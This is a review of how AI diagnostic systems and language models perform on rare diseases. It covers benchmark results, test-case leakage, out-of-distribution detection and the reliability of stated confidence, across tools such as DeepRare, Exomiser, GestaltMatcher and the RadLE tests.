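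Roy and colleagues looked for the best threshold by giving a wrong diagnosis a penalty of 1 point and an unnecessary abstention half a point. The total penalty was lowest when the system caught 92% of the unfamiliar cases. But unfamiliar cases made up 44% of the test set, about twice their share of the original collection. In a clinic where they are less common, the best threshold under the same penalties would make the system abstain less often and miss more of them.

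The combined system was better at detecting conditions that can kill or permanently harm a patient, with an AUROC of 0.892, although this came from only 64 cases. Detection also improved as the researchers added outlier conditions to the training data, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.794 with all 68, and was still improving slowly at that point. Hospitals with too few cases to diagnose each rare condition could still pool the cases they have to train a detector.

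### Why look-alikes escape detection

All three methods can miss a rare disease that resembles a common one. This could happen when a model trained to recognise common heart diseases receives a scan from a patient with late-onset Fabry disease. Germain and colleagues describe a late-onset form that may affect only the heart, where it thickens the muscle. Years of high blood pressure can also thicken heart muscle.

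The model may confidently label the scan of a patient with Fabry disease as heart disease from high blood pressure. The output score then gives no warning, and neither does distance in the model's internal representation, because the patient will be close to the many patients who do have high blood pressure. Training on outliers helps only if they share a feature with Fabry disease that is absent in heart disease from high blood pressure. Otherwise, raising the score for Fabry disease would also raise it for everyone with high blood pressure, which training penalises.

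If the scan contains no sign that distinguishes Fabry disease from other heart diseases, no method can identify it from the scan alone, and the patient needs another test, such as a measurement of the enzyme that is deficient in Fabry disease. If the scan does contain a subtle sign, the network may have learned not to use it because it didn't help to separate the diseases in the training data. Germain and colleagues list several studies that use AI to distinguish Fabry disease from other heart diseases on ECGs or magnetic resonance scans, so useful signs may well exist. But a developer would need examples or a description of Fabry disease to make a model use them.

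Differences in how an image was taken cause a similar problem. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, distance-based detectors catch obvious outliers but do poorly on subtle changes in image acquisition that still reduce a model's accuracy. A system may therefore give no warning even when it is unreliable for a particular patient or image.

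### The CXR-LT chest X-ray challenges

The CXR-LT challenges test how well current methods handle the long tail of uncommon findings on chest X-rays. Research teams train systems on the same X-rays, and the organisers score the systems on images with hidden labels. The first challenge, in 2023, covered findings that varied widely in frequency. The second, described in *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), added a task in which systems had to recognise diseases that were not in their training data.

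*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Teams trained systems on 142,928 X-rays with labels taken from radiology reports. The organisers tested the systems on images that radiologists had checked, with 30 known findings in one task and six unseen findings in another. Many of the findings are signs or medical devices, so the results are only indirect evidence about rare diseases.

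The main measure was average precision. For each finding, the organisers ranked the images from highest to lowest by the system's score. At each image that showed the finding, they calculated the proportion of images down to and including that one that showed it, and then averaged these proportions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of all images that show the finding.

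The winning system's mean average precision on the known findings was 0.585. It scored 0.734 on findings present in more than 10% of images and 0.468 on those present in 0.1% to 1%. Part of this drop comes from the measure, since a random ranking also scores lower on rarer findings. The system's AUROC was 0.926, but at the fixed threshold used in the challenge it detected only 30% of positive cases, averaged across findings. Small changes to the images, such as shifting them by 10% or adding noise, reduced its mean average precision from 0.585 to 0.529.

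Results for the rarest findings are too unstable to interpret. On findings below 0.1%, the winning team scored 0.826, while the other five teams scored between 0.038 and 0.381. For hydropneumothorax, a mixture of air and fluid around the lung, three teams scored 1.000, 0.167 and 0.013. A single positive image would produce these scores if the systems ranked it first, sixth and about 77th.

Several teams built on medical foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad medical data and then adapt to particular tasks. One team started from Ark+, which had already learned from more than 700,000 chest X-rays. The team's system scored 0.359 on findings present in 0.1% to 1% of images, compared with the winner's 0.468. This shows that training on a very large general collection doesn't guarantee good results on uncommon findings. It doesn't show that Ark+ was a weaker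 starting point than the winner's, because the systems differed in many other ways.

For the unseen findings, the teams used vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. A user supplies a phrase such as "goitre", and the model scores how well each X-ray matches it. The model needs no labelled examples of the finding, although the word may have appeared in the reports it was trained on. The winner averaged 0.432, but its scores varied widely between findings.

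| Unseen finding | Share of test images | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 71% | 0.878 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 9% | 0.640 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 9% | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) | 7% | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 4% | 0.127 |
| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 1% | 0.023 |

The score for scoliosis is less impressive than it looks, because a random ranking would score about 0.71. The results for bulla and goitre are better evidence that a model can recognise a finding from its description, since random rankings would score only about 0.09. Both findings can change the outline or texture of an X-ray in ways that are easy to describe. Infarction appeared in only three images, so its low score is weak evidence.

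Every image in this task showed at least one of the six findings, so the systems never had to tell abnormal X-rays from healthy ones. At the fixed threshold, the winning system still detected only 10% of positive cases, averaged across the six findings. Dong and colleagues also found that all three teams' systems did better on images from a second institution than on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. They warn against reading this as evidence that the systems generalise well. The second set had only 79 images, and the way the organisers selected them may have favoured obvious cases.

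### Comparing faces instead of naming syndromes

GestaltMatcher compares patients with one another, so it is not limited to a fixed list of diagnoses. Many genetic syndromes affect the shape of the face. The system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and searches a gallery of diagnosed patients for the most similar faces. *GestaltMatcher facilitates rare disease matching using facial phenotype descriptors* (2022) introduced it using photographs of 17,560 patients with 1,115 rare disorders. To add a syndrome, its developers only need to put a patient who has it in the gallery. *GestaltMML* (2023) contrasts this with DeepGestalt, whose developers have to retrain the model.

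Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*. Their database contains 11,548 patients with 710 disorders. They trained the network on the 349 disorders that had more than six patients each and kept the other 361 out of training. The system then ranked all 710 disorders for each test patient.

It put the correct disorder first for 48.8% of patients with a disorder seen in training and 23.8% of patients with an unseen one, with each disorder counting equally. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. A slightly simpler version of the system had a top-10 recall of 74.9% for seen disorders and 44.4% for unseen ones. The figures in the 2022 paper were 46.9% and 17.7%, but they came from a different set of patients and disorders, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than it appears.

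The disorders were "unseen" only in the sense that the network had not trained on them. The gallery contained other patients who had them, about 2.4 per disorder on average. If a disorder has no patient in the gallery, the system cannot suggest it and will return the nearest wrong answer. Facial comparison is also of little use for the many genetic disorders that do not affect the face. Hustinx and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of genetic disorders have recognisable facial features.

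The original system ranked disorders by the most similar face in the gallery, which favoured disorders with many photographs. Faces of people with different disorders often overlap in the system's representation, so a disorder with hundreds of photographs is more likely to include one that resembles the patient by chance. Hustinx and colleagues reduced the problem by also comparing the patient with the average face for each disorder. This change, together with averaging over several photographs of the patient where available, raised first-place accuracy from 38.5% to 48.8% for seen disorders and from 19.4% to 23.8% for unseen ones.

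This is also a reason for caution when a system explains its output by showing a clinician the most similar past patient. The resemblance may be real but provide little evidence about the diagnosis. A clinician could learn more from seeing how many patients with the disorder are in the gallery and how closely the current patient resembles them as a group.

Distinctive syndromes are easier for the system to match, as they are for people. In the 2022 study, three specialists rated how recognisable each syndrome was, and the researchers tested the system on 50 syndromes left out of its training. Accuracy tended to be higher for syndromes the specialists found more distinctive (a correlation of 0.40), while the relationship between accuracy and how common a syndrome was could have been due to chance. A very rare syndrome with an unusual face may be easier to identify than a more common one that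 looks like another condition.

Researchers also use the system to study newly described disorders. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* compares 11 people who have changes in both copies of this gene with 90 people who have ReNU syndrome, a known disorder involving the same gene. Before the comparison, the researchers removed ReNU patients from the system's training data so it could not have learned to group them together.

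### General models and patients with a known rare condition

These studies all test whether a system can recognise an uncommon condition or detect that a case is unfamiliar. None of them tests a general model on patients whose rare condition is already in their notes, like the woman with Fabry disease whose hospital calculates her risk of sepsis. Her doctor can learn very little about that risk score from good results on recognition.

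Congenital heart disease, which is fairly common as a group but includes many rare forms, raises the same issue. Some people are born with only one working pumping chamber, and their ECG can look abnormal even when they are well. A general model that estimates the risk of heart failure from an ECG might give them a high score at every visit. It might also miss a decline in their health if the warning signs differ from those in people with two chambers.

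Testing for this is simpler in one respect than searching for hidden subgroups, because researchers know which patients to examine. They could compare predicted risks with outcomes for everyone with the condition, and check whether patients who became ill had higher scores than those who did not. If the model predicted 20 cases of sepsis among 1,000 such patients and 50 occurred, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. For the rarest conditions, researchers would have to combine records from many countries or group conditions that affect the body in similar ways.

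Researchers would still have to work to find patients whose condition has no diagnostic code of its own. They would also need to allow for treatment, since doctors may watch these patients more closely and prevent some of the outcomes the model predicts.

If the diagnosis is in the record, hospitals could warn clinicians about these patients without out-of-distribution detection. A simple rule could display a note beside the score that nobody has tested the model in people with this condition. Clinicians would still not know whether the score was too high or too low, but they would have a reason to give it less weight than the patient's history and previous results.

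## Tests of diagnostic tools and language models on recorded rare-disease cases

Researchers usually test rare-disease tools on recorded cases in which the patient's diagnosis is already known. They give the tool the patient's findings without the diagnosis, then check how high the correct disease appears in its list. The usual measure is top-k recall, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the tool's first k, so top-1 recall is the share in which it comes first.

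### How three systems manage with few similar patients

Exomiser looks for the gene variant behind a patient's illness. Sequencing an exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins, can turn up hundreds of candidate variants, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Exomiser removes variants that are common in the general population, which are unlikely to cause a rare disease. It scores the rest by how much damage they probably do and checks whether they fit a plausible pattern of inheritance. It also compares the patient's phenotype terms with the recorded features of the diseases linked to each gene, and can use the effects of similar genes in animals. A gene ranks highly if its variant looks damaging and its disease resembles the patient's.

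Phenotype matching gives more weight to unusual findings. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, describe how an older tool, Phenomizer, does this with a measure called information content:

information content = −log₂(share of diseases that have the finding)

A finding's information content is 1 if 4,000 of 8,000 diseases can cause it, and about 10 if only eight can. Phenomizer matches each of the patient's findings to the closest one in a disease's description and averages the information content of these matches. It then estimates how often a random set of findings would score at least as high.

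The Zitnik Lab trained SHEPHERD on simulated patients and a knowledge graph, a network of known links between findings, genes and diseases. The model places each patient in an abstract space, close to the gene and disease most likely to be responsible. It can therefore suggest a disease even if no other patient in its data has it. SHEPHERD identified the correct gene for 40% of the 465 real patients, and the correct gene's average rank was 3.5.

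DeepRare uses a general language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, to direct a search. It converts the patient's notes into phenotype terms, searches the web and medical databases for them, and looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 past cases. It also runs two older matching tools and prompts a language model for suggestions. The main model drafts a list of five diseases from these results, looks up each disease, and assesses whether it fits the patient. If it rejects all five, the system starts again with a wider search.

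Mistakes in the phenotype terms, which are produced first, can affect every later step. Doctors who checked the terms for 366 patient records judged DeepRare's version incorrect in 13% of cases, compared with 58% for DeepSeek-V3 without DeepRare's extra steps.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested Exomiser and seven language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Each case listed 16 phenotype terms on average, and the language models also received details such as age and sex. Exomiser used phenotype matching alone, without genetic data, but still ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model. It ranked the right disease in its top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with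 36.8% for the language model.

When Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare, they reached the opposite conclusion, that language models consistently outperformed older diagnostic tools. DeepRare's top-1 recall averaged 57.2% over seven sets of cases. The table gives some of their averages, all based on phenotype terms without genetic data.

| System | Top-1 recall | Top-5 recall |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoBrain (older matching tool) | 26.8% | 53.1% |
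| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.1% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 33.4% | 51.2% |
| DeepRare | 57.2% | 67.5% |

The DeepRare study's figures conflict less with those of Reese and colleagues than its conclusions do. Reese and colleagues tested language models alone, and such models did only slightly better in the DeepRare study. Six of the eight general models averaged 25–28%, and the other two averaged 33%. PhenoBrain roughly matched most of them on top-1 recall and beat all of them on top-5 recall. DeepRare did far better than everything else, but it uses PhenoBrain as one of its tools. The study is good evidence for combining language models with search and older tools, but weak evidence that a language model alone beats an older tool.

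The two studies also used different comparators. Zhao and colleagues did not include Exomiser in their tests on phenotype terms, so the studies don't show how it would have compared with DeepRare on the same cases. Reese and colleagues also had a reason to favour one tool, Exomiser, since several of them belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed it. The best language model in their tests, o1-preview, dates from September 2024 and was well out of date when the journal version appeared in February 2026.

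DeepRare's average top-1 recall gives a set of 40 cases the same weight as a set of 2,283. If every case counts equally, it falls to about 44%, and DeepRare's lead over the best language model used alone shrinks from 24 percentage points to about 15.

The two studies also scored answers differently. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide whether any of the five listed diseases matched the correct one. Reese and colleagues converted the answers to standard disease codes and compared the codes, partly because people disagree about what counts as a match. In an earlier study of 80 difficult cases, two human scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese and colleagues also counted a broader diagnosis as correct if it included the right subtype, because doctors often cannot tell genetic subtypes apart without a genetic test.

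Code matching can penalise language models if the software fails to match a correct answer that is worded unusually. Jiang and colleagues checked for this in a similar test. Two clinical experts reviewed 190 answers that the software had not matched, and judged that it should have matched about 22% of them. Around half of the 190 were invalid or invented disease names. Adding the missing matches did not change whether the top answer was right in any of the cases, so this problem probably explains little of the difference between the studies.

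### When the test case is already in the reference material

Published cases have another weakness as tests, because a tool may have had access to the answer. Suppose a paper describes the first three children with a new syndrome. Some curators turn the children's descriptions into test cases, and others use the paper to write the syndrome's entry in the database that phenotype tools consult. A tool tested on one of these children then compares the child with a description based partly on that same child.

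Jiang and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in a later version of the collection Reese and colleagues used. The database entry for the correct disease cited the paper the case came from in 75% of cases, and in 20% that paper was the entry's only source. They removed everything that depended only on that paper and reran the tools.

| Tool and cases | Top-1 recall before | Top-1 recall after |
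|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL (another matching tool), all 2,227 test cases | 48.7% | 17.2% |
| Phenomizer, all 2,227 test cases | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| Phenomizer, 1,717 cases whose disease kept part of its entry | 37.2% | 15.8% |
| Phenomizer, 135 cases that were the only one from their paper | 55.6% | 34.8% |

Deleting information from a database could harm a tool's performance even without leakage. To check for this, the researchers compared two kinds of deletion on 597 of the cases. When they deleted the entries that came from the case's own paper, Phenomizer's top-1 recall fell from 42.4% to 19.4%. When they instead deleted the same number of similar entries from other papers, recall barely changed.

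The correction may still remove too much. If a paper describes three children, doctors can legitimately use what they learned from the first two to diagnose the third, but the correction removes all of that information. The 135 cases in the last row largely avoid this problem, and their fall was 21 percentage points instead of 33. That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two tools.

Jiang and colleagues did not test Exomiser, but it uses the same kind of disease descriptions, so its 35.5% may be too high by an unknown amount. Language models could have a similar advantage, because their training data may include the published case reports. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from 2026, had a top-1 recall of 16.6%, and Phenomizer had 12.2%. This comparison may be unfair to Phenomizer, because the correction removed its access to the papers but not what the language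 model may have learned from them in training.

If a test case comes from a published paper, DeepRare might also retrieve that paper and find the diagnosis in it when it searches the web for the patient's findings. Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of test cases from the case bank, but this would not stop a web search from finding the original report. The best protection is to test on private hospital records. DeepRare's top-1 recall was 58.3% on 975 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, so leakage from published papers cannot account for all of its success.

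Jiang and colleagues also found that a language model and a phenotype tool tend to succeed on different patients. They trained a small model to combine the two lists of suggested diseases, giving more weight to the list that looked more reliable for each patient. It estimates reliability from how far the lists agree and how well the patient's findings match each disease. Combining DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Phenomizer this way raised top-1 recall to 21.8%.

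The combined system can also show a clinician which findings match a suggested disease if that disease is among Phenomizer's first 100, as it was for 91% of the system's correct answers. The system was right 53% of the time when it moved a disease ranked second to tenth by Phenomizer to the top, but only 10% of the time when it chose one from outside the first 100. A clinician could reasonably be more suspicious of suggestions from outside the first 100.

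### How much information the system receives

A language model can read a patient's whole record, but many tests give it only a list of phenotype terms. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of input in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*. They built RareSeek-R1 by training an existing language model on about 149,000 texts on rare diseases, including nearly 49,000 hospital records. Its top-1 recall was 68.4% on 4,306 other records from the same hospitals, but only 19.2% when they gave it just the phenotype terms from those records.

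Exomiser did even worse on these records, with a top-1 recall of 5.7%. Software had extracted the phenotype terms automatically, and many had nothing to do with the rare disease. When the researchers kept only the terms that matched the recorded description of the correct disease, Exomiser's top-5 recall rose from 13% to 43% in patients with more than four such terms. Hospitals could not filter terms this way, because it requires knowing the diagnosis, but the improvement shows that irrelevant terms caused much of the poor performance. Expert selection of terms probably explains much of Exomiser's better performance in the study by Reese and colleagues.

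GPT-5's results follow a similar pattern in two studies. *RareLens*, the source of the last two rows, tested language models on the same cases at two stages of care.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Study | Cases | Top-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly phenotype terms from public cases | Yang and colleagues | 1,197 | 35.3% |
| Full hospital records | Yang and colleagues | 283 | 57.8% |
| Patient's history at the first visit | *RareLens* | 8,567 | 57.1% |
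| The same history with later test results | *RareLens* | 8,567 | 81.0% |

The first three rows describe different patients, so only the last two are directly comparable. The system that *RareLens* (2026) presents had higher top-1 recall than GPT-5 at both stages, with 65.5% at the first visit and 88.4% after the test results. Adding test results improved recall by more than 20 percentage points for both systems, while switching from GPT-5 to the specialised system improved it by seven or eight.

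A full record may contain information that a doctor would not have at the start. Yang and colleagues list useful information that phenotype terms leave out, including genetic findings, treatments and the patient's response to them. If a doctor has already ordered a specific enzyme test or started a treatment used for only a few diseases, the record reveals what the doctor suspects. A high score on such records shows that a system can recognise a disease after much of the investigation is complete, but the same system may do much worse when nobody has yet thought of a rare disease.

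RareSeek-R1 did not lose accuracy on records from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. Its top-1 recall on 283 such records was 71.9%. Its accuracy varied more between types of disease than between hospitals. On records from its own hospitals, top-1 recall was above 80% for rare tumours but 29% for rare immune diseases.

On the public cases in the table's first row, GPT-5 was also ahead of Exomiser, by 35.3% to 23.2%. Reese and colleagues found the reverse order with older language models. Exomiser's top-10 recall on these cases was 57.5%, about the same as RareSeek-R1's. A clinician who reads the first ten suggestions would therefore find the right disease about equally often with either tool, even though RareSeek-R1 ranked it first far more often.

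None of these studies tested the strongest language models available at the end of 2026. The most recent model tested was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Jiang and colleagues gave only phenotype terms and basic details such as age and sex. Its 16.6% result is therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model could perform with a full record.

### From curated cases to hospital records

DeepRare's results varied greatly between sets of cases. Zhao and colleagues highlight a top-1 recall of 78% on the MME set and 74% on MyGene2, but these figures match the results of DeepRare versions built on other language models. The table gives the results for the version built on DeepSeek-V3, which produced the 57.2% average.

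| Set | Source of cases | Cases | DeepRare | DeepSeek-V3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | Researchers' submissions | 624 | 72.6% | 40.1% |
| MyGene2 | Patients' submissions | 146 | 72.6% | 20.8% |
| MME | Published papers | 40 | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| HMS | Clinic in Hannover, Germany | 88 | 57.0% | 42.1% |
| LIRICAL | Published papers | 370 | 56.0% | 33.2% |
| DDD | Published papers | 2,283 | 43.0% | 34.0% |
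| MIMIC | Hospital records from Boston | 1,875 | 29.2% | 14.6% |

The fall from over 70% to 29% is a generalisation gap, a drop in performance from the cases used in development to later patients. Some of the gap comes from the case bank. Zhao and colleagues report that the bank contained cases very similar to those in MME and RAMEDIS. Searching the bank raised GPT-4o's top-1 recall on MME from 2.5% to 62.5%, but made no difference on the cases from the Hannover clinic.

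A test on 153 patients from Xinhua Hospital is a better guide to rare conditions, because their diseases did not appear in the case bank. DeepSeek-V3 alone had a top-1 recall of 26.1%, and the full DeepRare system had 37.3%. Searching for similar cases still helped a little, because patients with related diseases can offer clues. DeepRare is still useful for diseases missing from the case bank, but its accuracy on them is far below its headline average.

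Errors in the answer key may also explain part of the low score on MIMIC, a large database of patients from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues identified rare diseases there by giving GPT-4o the ICD-10 codes in each patient's record. Most rare diseases share their code with other conditions, so the diagnosis counted as correct may sometimes be wrong or too vague.

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, criticise tests that rely on such codes or on tidy published cases. They used software to search the notes of 1,000 MIMIC patients for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. At least three of the students agreed on a rare disease in 145 patients. These patients averaged 128 phenotype terms each, compared with averages of 4 to 19 in the DeepRare test sets. The best of five open-weight language models put the right disease first for 20.3% of the 192 diagnoses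 and in its top ten for 40.1%.

If a patient comes to hospital after a fall and the notes also mention a rare disease, most of the 128 terms may have nothing to do with that disease. Even an excellent doctor might then be unable to identify it from the list. The test also used models much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the study shows how different a hospital record is from the dozen or so well-chosen findings in a typical published case.

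The hardest cases in any of these tests came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people other doctors have been unable to diagnose. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) gave two language models the clinical summaries of 90 patients who had received a diagnosis after a median of 7.6 years. VUMC's *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports that GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis for 13.3% of patients and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, for 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for the original clinical review.

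These percentages amount to 12, nine and five patients, so the differences are uncertain. The models may also have benefited from hindsight, because some of the patients were diagnosed as early as 2016 and the models learned from text written years later, possibly including the first good descriptions of some of the diseases. But GPT-4o took five seconds and cost three cents per patient, and gave a helpful suggestion for 23.3% of them. At that price, even a low success rate could be worthwhile, as long as following up the wrong suggestions doesn't cost too much.

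SHEPHERD's 40% came from patients in the same network, but it measures how often the tool found the gene responsible. Finding the gene does not always settle the diagnosis. Reese and colleagues give the example of *LMNA*, which is linked to 11 diseases.

### Results for diseases with few test cases

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 2,919 diseases, most of them with very few cases. DeepRare's top-1 recall was above 80% for 31.8% of the diseases with ten or fewer cases, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 2.5% for a smaller medical model.

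The limit of ten applies to cases in the test data. A disease could have three test cases and still have hundreds in the case bank or in the papers the language model was trained on. This result therefore does not show how DeepRare performs on diseases it has little information about.

DeepRare can also pass the 80% mark for a disease with only one test case by getting that case right, which makes its recall 100%. With two to five cases, it has to get all of them right, and with six it can miss one. The comparison between systems is still fair, since they were tested on the same cases. But a clinician cannot conclude from the result that DeepRare is more than 80% accurate for almost a third of very rare diseases.

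### Comparison with doctors and the value of genetic data

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases, on 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital. DeepRare put the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases, and the doctors did so in 54.6% on average. DeepRare included the correct disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the doctors.

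The doctors could use search engines but not AI. They worked from the same phenotype terms as DeepRare, without seeing the original notes or the patient. Doctors normally ask further questions, examine the patient and order tests, and the comparison measured none of this. DeepRare's case bank also held 4,845 earlier cases from the same hospital. The doctors' instructions allowed them to list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, which put them at a further disadvantage in the top-five comparison. The result shows that DeepRare can suggest diagnoses from a short list of findings better than experienced doctors can, but not that it would diagnose patients better in a clinic.

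Genetic data made a much larger difference. With exome data, DeepRare's top-1 recall rose from 39.9% to 69.1% in 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital, and from 33.3% to 63.6% in 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan. This makes sense because phenotype terms alone often cannot separate the many genetic diseases that look alike.

On the same data, Exomiser reached 55.9% at Xinhua and 58.0% in Hunan. DeepRare led by 22 patients at Xinhua and nine in Hunan. Much of DeepRare's performance probably comes from Exomiser, since DeepRare runs Exomiser on the patient's variants and passes the results to the language model.

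Exomiser did better in a study cited by Reese and colleagues, where it ranked the correct gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme. This figure is not directly comparable with the results from China, because all of these patients had a confirmed genetic diagnosis and the study counted genes instead of diseases. But it shows that an older tool can be highly accurate when the evidence includes a clear genetic cause.

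In February 2026, DeepRare's developers planned to validate it on a larger set of 20,000 real cases within six months, according to WAM's *Chinese research team develops AI-powered diagnostic system for rare diseases* (2026).

### Screening patients before anyone suspects a rare disease

All of these tests start with a patient who has a rare disease. At a first visit, a doctor usually does not know whether the patient has one, and most patients with the same symptoms have a common condition. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this earlier stage that uses the patient's history and examination findings to estimate the risk of any rare disease. The researchers had ten language models assess each case, used machine learning to combine their scores, and trained a small model to reproduce the result. A hospital can run this model on its own computers.

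RareAlert had an AUROC of 0.917. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 77.8% and its specificity 93.5%. Of the patients it flagged, 81.8% had a rare disease.

That last figure comes from a dataset in which about 24% of the cases were rare diseases. If only 100 of 10,000 patients at a first visit had an undiagnosed rare disease, RareAlert would flag 78 of them and about 640 others, so about 11% of flagged patients would have a rare disease. A flag could still help a doctor decide whom to ask a few more questions, but it would be a poor reason to send every flagged patient for genetic testing.

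A more serious concern is that RareAlert may have learned partly to distinguish case reports from hospital notes. Chen and colleagues found their candidates for the rare group in published case reports and took additional cases from MIMIC. The two sources differ in style, and people who write case reports already know the diagnosis and tend to emphasise the findings that point to it. A fairer test would use first-visit notes from the same clinics for both groups, written before anyone knew which patients had a rare disease.

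## Measurements of confidence on rare and difficult cases

Clinical AI systems often give a confidence figure, such as 80%, with a diagnosis. A developer can take this figure from a classifier's output, ask a language model to state it, run one model repeatedly and count how often the answer stays the same, or check how many different models agree. These figures mean different things, and any of them can mislead when the patient has a rare condition.

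### Output scores

Researchers usually treat a classifier's highest probability as its confidence. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, cite earlier work in which more elaborate methods did not consistently outperform this simple measure.

A model's confidence score must be converted before a clinician can read it as a chance of being right. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests open language models on the Spanish medical residency exam, which penalises wrong answers. Answering a question is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least 25%. But a model's probabilities for the four options add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least 25%, and a rule based on the raw scores would never leave a question blank. The researchers instead sorted the model's answers on seven other exams into ten groups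 by confidence. They used the share of correct answers in each group as the estimated chance of being right for new answers with similar confidence.

This translation depends on a record of earlier answers. If a system has assessed only three patients with a rare condition, the developer has to use its record on other conditions, and the result may be far too optimistic for the rare one.

### Stated confidence and the RadLE tests

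A language model's answer can also include a confidence level, given as a number or in words. The model generates this level as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match how often the model is right.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests language models on difficult medical scans. The first version of its test, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), has 50 cases. Specialist radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. By November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro had overtaken the trainees with 51% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025). These results measure only accuracy, because the researchers told the models in the prompt to leave out any statement of uncertainty.

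The second version, RadLE 2.0, also measures confidence. The lab has tested 16 models on its 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, or replies "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

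A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The maximum works out at ten points per case. With equal gains and losses, a model that was right on 30% of cases and fully confident every time would score −800, while a model that declined every case would score zero. A highly confident answer is therefore worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

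Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy but did not lead on the main score. The lab found that several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. A hospital that selected a system by accuracy alone could choose one whose stated confidence is of little use.

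Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since this test, so the gap with radiologists may have narrowed. The lab plans to keep adding models and has announced a full scientific paper.

RadLE is also only indirect evidence about rare conditions, because a hard case is not necessarily a rare one. For the first version, both radiologists who selected the cases had to have come across them in the previous five years. GPT-5 missed a case of acute appendicitis, which is common. A scan can be difficult because the sign is faint or in an awkward place, even if the model was trained on thousands of examples of the disease. With a rare disease, the sign may be obvious, but the model may have been trained on very few examples.

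### Repeated answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer can ask it ten times and count how often each diagnosis appears. If nine of the ten answers are Fabry disease, the model seems more certain than if the answers include five different diseases.

Repeating a question measures how stable a model's answer is, but a stable answer can be wrong. Datta and colleagues ran each model three times on the RadLE cases. GPT-5's scores agreed substantially between runs, although it averaged only 30%. This shows that a model can fail consistently on the same cases. It is limited evidence that the model repeats the same answers, because the researchers compared scores, and three different wrong diagnoses would all have scored zero.

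The system in *RareLens* also gave consistent risk scores for rare disease when the researchers ran it three times on 500 cases. The scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. This means another run would rarely change a score much, but it doesn't show that the score is right. If a model has learned to associate thick heart muscle with high blood pressure, it may give high blood pressure as the cause on every run for a patient who has Fabry disease.

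### Disagreement between models

Agreement between models might be better evidence, since their training differs, but the models in *RareLens* often disagreed. When the researchers asked for the risk that a patient had any rare disease, most pairs of models gave the same score in fewer than 20% of cases, and some pairs differed by as much as 26 points on average. For patients with a rare disease, the models together suggested an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per case at the first visit. Any two top-five lists typically shared only one or two diagnoses.

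The researchers used this disagreement to improve the answers by training a system to weight the models' outputs. This system did better than taking the mean, median or most common answer. RareAlert, the screening part of the system, correctly assessed 47% to 74% of the cases that each individual model got wrong, and 39% of those that at least ten models got wrong.

These figures show that the models' errors differ but overlap. Across all patients, RareAlert had a sensitivity of 78% and an even higher specificity. If its errors were independent of the other models' errors, it should have recovered at least about 78% of the cases they got wrong. It recovered fewer, so some cases are evidently hard for every model, perhaps because the models were trained on much the same literature. When choosing a diagnosis, the full system recovered only 15.3% of the cases that ten or more models missed.

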